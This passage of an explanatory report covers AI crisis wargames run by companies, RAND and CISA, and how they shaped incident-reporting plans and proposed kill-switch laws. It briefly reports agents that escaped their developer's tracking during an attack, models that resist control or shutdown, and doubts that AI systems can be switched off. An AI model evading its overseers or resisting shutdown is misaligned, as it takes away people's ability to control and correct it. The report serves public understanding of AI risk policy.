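AI companies run their own exercises. Curi reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what would happen after an AI-related catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

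The planning Curi describes is mainly political. The executives expect public anger and a rush to restrict AI, and they put much of their effort into educating members of Congress to influence the laws that follow. RAND's players, who faced the same event from the government's side, kept finding that the government had no plan ready. If that remains true, officials rushing to write emergency rules may start from text the companies prepared.

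Companies have also rehearsed the technical side. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy included incident readiness exercises, though Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Outsiders have little to compare such exercises with, because few leading companies had published plans for shutting down a model that resists control, according to a Guidelight AI Standards report described in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*.

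The US government's first exercises covered more familiar dangers. In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered officials and companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia for a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the organisers kept the scenario secret but said it concerned "threats we are seeing now". CISA ran a second exercise that September.

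On July 21, House committee members played Red Kraken, an exercise that simulated a crisis with China. The same day, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, in which the American company had lost track of its own agents.

### From exercise to policy

At least one published plan, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* from January 2025, credits the two 2024 exercises as a source. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. RAND's players asked for this kind of document, but the playbook covers a much narrower problem than a model that attacks somebody else.

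The October 2026 guidance, which is mainly for companies that train and test the agents, recommends "drills and simulations" for control incidents, covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company that follows it will know whom to notify, but the officials it notifies also need a plan, and Michael's reporting process would be the natural place to start.

Any influence from the games about AGI is harder to trace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of the September 2025 forum that included RAND researchers. It was published six months before the July attack and recommended wargames on loss of control, arrangements for companies to report incidents, and a government-wide hub for AI risks modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. By October 2026, the government had a coordinating body and was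 designing a reporting process, but the incidents alone were reason enough to create both. In October 2025, RAND published its players' request for a framework with AI companies. The White House put Michael in charge of reporting a year later, days after the visa applications became public.

Congress may be a more promising route. The forum's participants included Representative Ted Lieu, who has since proposed a law with a Republican colleague that would require a kill switch for advanced AI. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there were signs kill switches and mandatory incident reporting could attract enough votes to override a presidential veto. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, and Robot Insurgency players had doubts about switches for robots and cars.
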